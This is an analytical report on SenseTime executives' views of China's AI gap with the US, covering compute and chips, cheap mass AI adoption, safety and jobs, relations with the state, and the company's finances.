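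SenseTime's chief scientist, Lin Dahua, thinks Chinese companies spend too much effort on catching up. In a podcast interview quoted by DoNews, he said that when a leading foreign company releases a new technique, many Chinese companies soon follow. His own team looks for tasks that GPT and Gemini do badly and asks whether more data would fix them. One example he gave is judging how an object looks from another viewpoint, where larger models trained on more data sometimes did worse. This is a sensible way to choose research problems, but it means that a SenseTime win on such a task would be weak evidence of the size of the general gap.

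### Computing power and chips

The best-known estimate of the compute gap from anyone at SenseTime comes from Xu Bing, not Xu Li. In Macau in May 2024, Xu Bing cited a tenfold American lead over China. He added that substantial investment could narrow it, according to Caixin's *Investment Key to China Closing AI Gap With U.S., SenseTime Executive Says* (2024). At a conference in Hong Kong a few days later, he spoke of "a 10 times gap" between the resources available in Asia and those of "the US leaders". Because the first statement compares two countries and the second compares a region with a few companies, the figure is better read as an order of magnitude than as a measurement.

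According to Bloomberg's *China Chipmakers Are Catching Up Fast in AI, SenseTime's Xu Says* (2024), Xu Bing said it was unclear how far behind China was, and that some people estimated one year and others three. His own prediction had no date: "In the long run, compute won't be a gap." A summary above one version of the Hong Kong story, Free Malaysia Today's *Chinese AI pioneer highlights local chipmakers' rapid AI progress* (2024), has created a misunderstanding. It reads as a forecast that China will close the compute gap within one to three years, but Xu Bing made no such forecast in the interview.

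Xu Li has said less about chips. Apart from his 2021 objection to the US listing of SenseTime, his most relevant remark came at the V6 launch in April 2025, when he told Cao that the industry's early strategy of making models ever larger had "hit a wall" because text was running out. If he was right, extra chips would give American companies less of an advantage. But developers also need chips to train models by trial and error and to serve customers. SenseTime's platform processed 6 trillion tokens a day in October 2026, up from 2.4 trillion in July, DoNews reported.

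SenseTime acknowledged in a company text, published by the semiconductor news site ijiwei (2025), that production of Chinese chips was limited, there were too many types and utilisation was low. The variety creates extra work because software written for one company's chip often needs reworking for another's.

Chinese companies have made progress on that problem. When SenseTime released a small model, SenseNova Loop-9B, on 17 November 2026, more than 10 Chinese chipmakers had it running on their hardware the same day, according to the state-run Global Times (Chen Qingrui, 2026, *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*). Z.ai ran a larger model, GLM-5.3-Flash, entirely on 100,000 Chinese chips during a trial before its release. Both examples involve running a finished model, and training a very large one is harder because it also needs advanced memory and fast connections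 between thousands of processors.

American chips have meanwhile become harder for Chinese companies to get. On 19 November 2026 the US began to require licences for some transfers of advanced chips to data centres outside China that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Two days earlier Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had forecast quarterly revenue of $130 billion, assuming no data centre computing revenue from China. Chen Qingrui gives no updated ratio between the two countries. Xu Bing's tenfold figure is now two and a half years old, and both sides have built a great deal since, so it may be too high or too low today. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, told the newspaper that domestic chips could meet market demand, but he cautioned that closer cooperation between chipmakers and model developers might not close the overall gap right away.

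## What does he expect of Chinese companies and the state?

Xu Li expects Chinese companies to make AI cheap and get as many people as possible to use it. He asks little of the state in public, and most of his remarks on policy support what the government already does. When he talks about safety, he focuses mainly on how a product affects the person using it.

### From the "super moment" to AI for everyone

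At WAIC 2024, Xu said that AI was still far from its "super moment", when it would shake up whole industries. According to *SenseTime wants to create "Super Moment"* (Liu, 2024), his reason was that AI had not yet gone deep into industries or caused broad changes in society. Liu wrote that other Chinese developers were by then betting on applications, while SenseTime concentrated on the performance of its models.

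By WAIC 2026 Xu was emphasising price. According to 央视财经, he argued that when a disruptive technology overturns an industry, it tends to become infrastructure and its cost falls sharply, so AI tools would no longer be a privilege of the few. He didn't explain why costs fall. One possible reason is that much of a data centre's cost is the same whether its chips are busy or idle, so heavier use spreads that cost over more tasks. Lower prices can then attract still more users.

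Xu offered SenseTime's own products as evidence. Its office assistant, Raccoon, had more than 20 million users, 3 million of them active each week. He said they were increasingly "super individuals", people who can use AI to do work that used to need a specialist. 东方财富网 also reported his example of a university student whose short film, made on SenseTime's platform, drew 150 million views. These figures show that AI reaches many people, but not that it has brought the change to industries that Xu found missing in 2024. Chen Danian, who chairs a Shanghai AI incubator, was less satisfied. He said at the same conference that AI applications had not yet truly benefited everyday users, according to *Global Business Leaders Share Views on the Future of China's AI Sector* (Peng, Ning and colleagues, 2026).

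Cheap AI is also part of SenseTime's business plan. In the company's half-year results, published in August, Xu said that cutting the cost of tokens would strengthen "cost‑based pricing power" and let the company "move beyond pure price competition" (SenseTime, 2026). SenseTime therefore seems to plan to keep some of the savings. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, rose by 4.3 percentage points to 43.4% in the first nine months of 2026, according to a later update (SenseTime, 2026). Prices can fall while margins rise, but Xu's promise of AI for everyone does not commit the company to charging as little as it can.

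### A route to AGI or a goal in itself?

Xu does not clearly argue that wide use would help a company build AGI, though it could bring in money for research and data for training. In the half-year results, he linked more users to recurring revenue and the group's development, not to AGI. Elsewhere in the release, SenseTime said it was advancing towards "physical AGI" through a loop that includes "high‑value delivery", but did not explain how delivery would improve its models.

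Lin Dahua came closer to the data argument at a forum in Hong Kong in December 2025. According to SenseTime's summary (2025), he described a closed loop between AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) and the settings they work in, which would eventually allow "continuous self-evolution".

Xu's New Year's Eve speech is the best evidence that he values wide use for its own sake. He said that technical breakthroughs were not enough for AI to define the era, because society also had to understand it and form new habits. He said AI would be truly popular once children worked with it naturally. He devoted much of the speech to education, including teaching programmes that SenseTime had taken to more than 3,200 Chinese schools. He was talking about companionship when he said that "Humans are driving the evolution of AI", though the line could refer to learning from users.

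The distinction may matter less in China than in an American laboratory. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues write in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) that Chinese labs define AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and see it as one long-term goal among several. By that definition, a company that gets AI to do useful work in one industry after another is already making progress towards AGI.

### Safety and jobs

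At WAIC 2026 Xu called for AI to develop within safety boundaries. The technology site IT之家 (2026) reported in *优秀的 AI 产品不应制造依赖，而是助力人类成长* that he counted product design as part of safety. He said a good product should extend people's abilities instead of replacing them, and help them grow instead of making them dependent. 央视财经 quoted him as saying that technology is neither good nor bad in itself, and that the rules placed on it determine what products companies build. He did not specify the rules or who should write them.

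Xu does not discuss loss of control, the possibility that people could no longer direct or stop an advanced AI system, in any of these reports or in the New Year's Eve speech. The words "out of control" appear in that speech only as the title of a Kevin Kelly book that Xu cites. He may have addressed the subject elsewhere.

Xi Jinping did raise loss of control in his keynote at the same conference. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. She cautioned that Chinese officials may mean something broader than Western safety researchers do, including the preservation of human judgement. Xu's concern about dependence fits that broader meaning. He doesn't discuss loss of control in the narrower sense, which is typical of Chinese developers, since Graylin and colleagues found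 it largely absent from the labs' priorities. The labs generally treated safety as regulatory compliance.

Xu accepted that AI will eliminate some jobs, mainly those that follow set procedures and have a computer system at both ends. IT之家 reported that he called this certain, while 证券时报 (Securities Times) reported that he said only that it may happen. He expected new occupations and new kinds of company to more than make up for the losses, and cited World Economic Forum figures of 92 million jobs lost and 170 million created by 2030. He said these numbers were only a small part of what AI would bring.

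The figures, from the Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, support him less than he suggests. The report drew on a survey of employers, and its totals cover all the main causes of change in jobs, including ageing populations and the move to clean energy. For AI and information processing alone, the Forum expected 11 million new jobs and 9 million lost, a much narrower margin. Xu may be right that AI will advance faster than the forecast assumed, but faster progress could destroy more jobs as well as create more. The totals also don't show whether a clerk who loses a job could do any of the new ones.

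### What he says about the state

Xu spoke most directly about policy at the Hong Kong forum, which SenseTime held with the city's public science park operator. He said the company benefited from Hong Kong's favourable policies and would "bridge the 'national AI strategy' and the 'global innovation network'". He did not ask for a subsidy, a law or a public computing programme.

SenseTime's relationship with the state also shows in its projects. The company is helping to build Hong Kong's largest computing centre for domestic chips and has set up a cluster of Chinese chips in Saudi Arabia, according to Securities Times' *商汤上半年营收同比增长23.4% 上市后首次实现IFRS口径盈利*. In July 2026 Caixin reported plans for five domestic clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. Xu takes part in this work himself. The programme SenseTime (2025) published for its WAIC 2025 forum lists him for the launch of a domestically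 built office machine with the state-owned computer maker China Great Wall, and for the signing of an agreement with Huawei to develop native multimodal models on its Ascend chips.

The same programme names Xu as rotating chair of the presidium of the AI committee of the All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce. The federation represents private businesses under the leadership of the Communist Party. It passes companies' proposals to the government and explains official policy to companies. Its AI committee hosted the forum, SenseTime organised it, and the federation's Shanghai branch launched its own AI committee there. The post gives Xu a platform and useful contacts, but no power to regulate. Graylin and colleagues report that companies often regard access to city and provincial leaders as the most valuable help local governments give them.

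The forum's title began with "AI+", the name of the government's programme for spreading AI through the economy. Premier Li Qiang introduced the programme in March 2024, four months before Xu's "super moment" remark. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. On 31 July 2026 the CPPCC, China's top political advisory body, in which the federation has its own seats, met to discuss taking the programme further (CPPCC, 2026).

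Xu's call for AI to go deep into industries and reach everyone is therefore very close to official policy. This does not make it insincere, but Samm Sacks of the think tank New America observed in the DigiChina forum that companies may benefit from aligning with what officials signal at WAIC. Xu's call is also not unusual. Peng and colleagues quote Yang Zaifei, chief executive of Haizhi Technology, urging the industry to stop merely pursuing larger models.

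Xi's speech went further than Xu's on regulation. According to Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, Xi called for new AI laws, technical monitoring of risks and emergency response mechanisms, and reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI. She expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies can release. Graylin and colleagues cite press reports that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models. Such limits could hurt SenseTime, whose overseas revenue grew 127% in the first half of 2026.

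### Can SenseTime pay for this strategy?

SenseTime's revenue reached 3.79 billion yuan (roughly $530 million) in the first three quarters of 2026, up 30.4% from a year earlier. Growth sped up in the third quarter, when revenue from generative AI more than doubled. The company's nine-month update did not include a profit or loss figure, so the half-year accounts are the best guide to whether it can support itself.

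| First half of 2026 | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 2.91 |
| Research and development | 1.76 |
| Other gains, mainly from investments and sales of subsidiaries | 2.13 |
| Reported profit | 0.62 |
| Adjusted loss | 0.39 |
| Net cash used in operations | 0.76 |
| Cash and term deposits at the end of June | 13.0 |

The reported profit was SenseTime's first since its listing, but TMTPost's *商汤的6亿利润，从哪来？* explains that it depended on the other gains. The adjusted loss excludes unrealised investment gains and some other items, such as share-based pay. It was two-thirds smaller than a year earlier, partly because SenseTime spent less. Research and development spending still equalled 60% of revenue, but it fell by 17.1%, mainly because staff costs fell. The company had cut its workforce from 6,113 at the end of 2021 to 2,472 at the end of 2025.

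SenseTime also has trouble collecting what it is owed. Caixin reported that receivables more than three years old came to 3.26 billion yuan, or 46.3% of the total. Operations and investments together used about 4.5 billion yuan of cash in six months. At that pace, the company's cash and deposits would last about a year and a half without new funding. It has been raising money by selling shares, but when the share price falls, it has to issue more of them to raise the same amount. The price touched a 52-week low of HK$1.02 on 18 November 2026, according to Securities Times' *商汤前三季度收入增长30.4%，生成式AI提速* (2026).

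American companies spend far more. Google's parent, Alphabet, reported $49.3 billion in research and development spending for 2024, about a hundred times SenseTime's 2026 rate of roughly $500 million a year. The comparison is rough because Alphabet's figure covers much besides AI.

### Concentrated spending or wide use?

The argument against Xu's approach is that someone has to pay for the advances that later become cheap. Schaefer notes that frontier models are expensive to train and that developers need more revenue as models grow. Mass use may not provide that revenue, since Graylin and colleagues found that general assistants and other text services earn little in China, with video generation the exception.

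MiniMax, a Chinese rival, increased research and development spending by 138.8% in the first half of 2026 and made a larger adjusted loss, TMTPost reported. Its revenue was less than a third of SenseTime's, yet SenseTime's market value in late August was about 60% of MiniMax's. Investors were evidently willing to pay for fast growth, which makes it easier for MiniMax to keep spending.

In Xu's favour, a company can get more from each chip and can choose a field where a small budget is enough to get near the front. SenseTime reported that SenseNova Loop-9B performs comparably to a model three times its size. According to Securities Times, after SenseTime moved some work to domestic chips, it could process about five times as many tokens with the same number of high-end chips. The best evidence is in image generation, where SenseTime reported in a November 2026 update that U1 Pro had risen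 in the Design Arena ranking to just behind OpenAI's GPT Image 2 series and well ahead of Google's Nano Banana 2.1.

Efficiency helps Chinese companies less in competing across every area, because American companies can adopt many of the same savings and apply them to far more chips. Chinese hardware also makes Xu's promise of low prices harder to keep. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking thousands of them, which Graylin and colleagues judge works for training but is considerably less effective at reducing the cost per token.

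Wide use helps most where customers need a reliable, affordable tool more than the most capable model, as in much office work. It can pay for further research only if revenue from those customers exceeds computing costs. SenseTime does not publish separate margins for its businesses, so outsiders can't tell whether its generative AI makes money after equipment costs.
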